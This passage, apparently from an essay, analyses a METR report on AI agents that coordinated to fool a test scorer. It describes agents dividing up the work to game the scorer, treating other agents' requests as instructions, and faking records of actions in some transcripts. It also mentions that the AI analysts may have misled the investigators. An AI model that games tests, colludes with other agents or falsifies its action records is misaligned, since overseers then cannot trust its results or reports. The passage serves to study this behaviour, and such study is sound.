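The incident is better evidence of adopted ends than any of the experiments above. The agents divided up the work and tried new ways to fool the scorer when others failed. This suggests that their end was to pass the test and that information about the scorer was a means to it, though some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others. One gave up a large remaining budget, reasoning that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it may not have thought it was sacrificing much. Another called off an experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed what the others might learn. An OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

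METR is fairly cautious about its conclusion. The investigators had no time to check the table's classifications in detail, and they caught the AI analysts making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5 per cent of the attackers also used, and METR can't rule out that the analysts were deliberately misleading. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked records of actions, although the fakes METR found were all small tests.

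The report doesn't show that the agents found anything appealing, or that they had goals that would outlast the test. METR didn't investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. It also couldn't experiment on the model behind about 95 per cent of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated it. An experimenter could put a similar model in a properly sealed copy of the test and give the agents a full description of a scorer that really checks how each one got its flag. The agents would know how the scorer worked but would still lack a legitimate solution. If they stopped looking for outside data, that would support METR's conclusion. If they kept looking, they were probably trying to find solutions.
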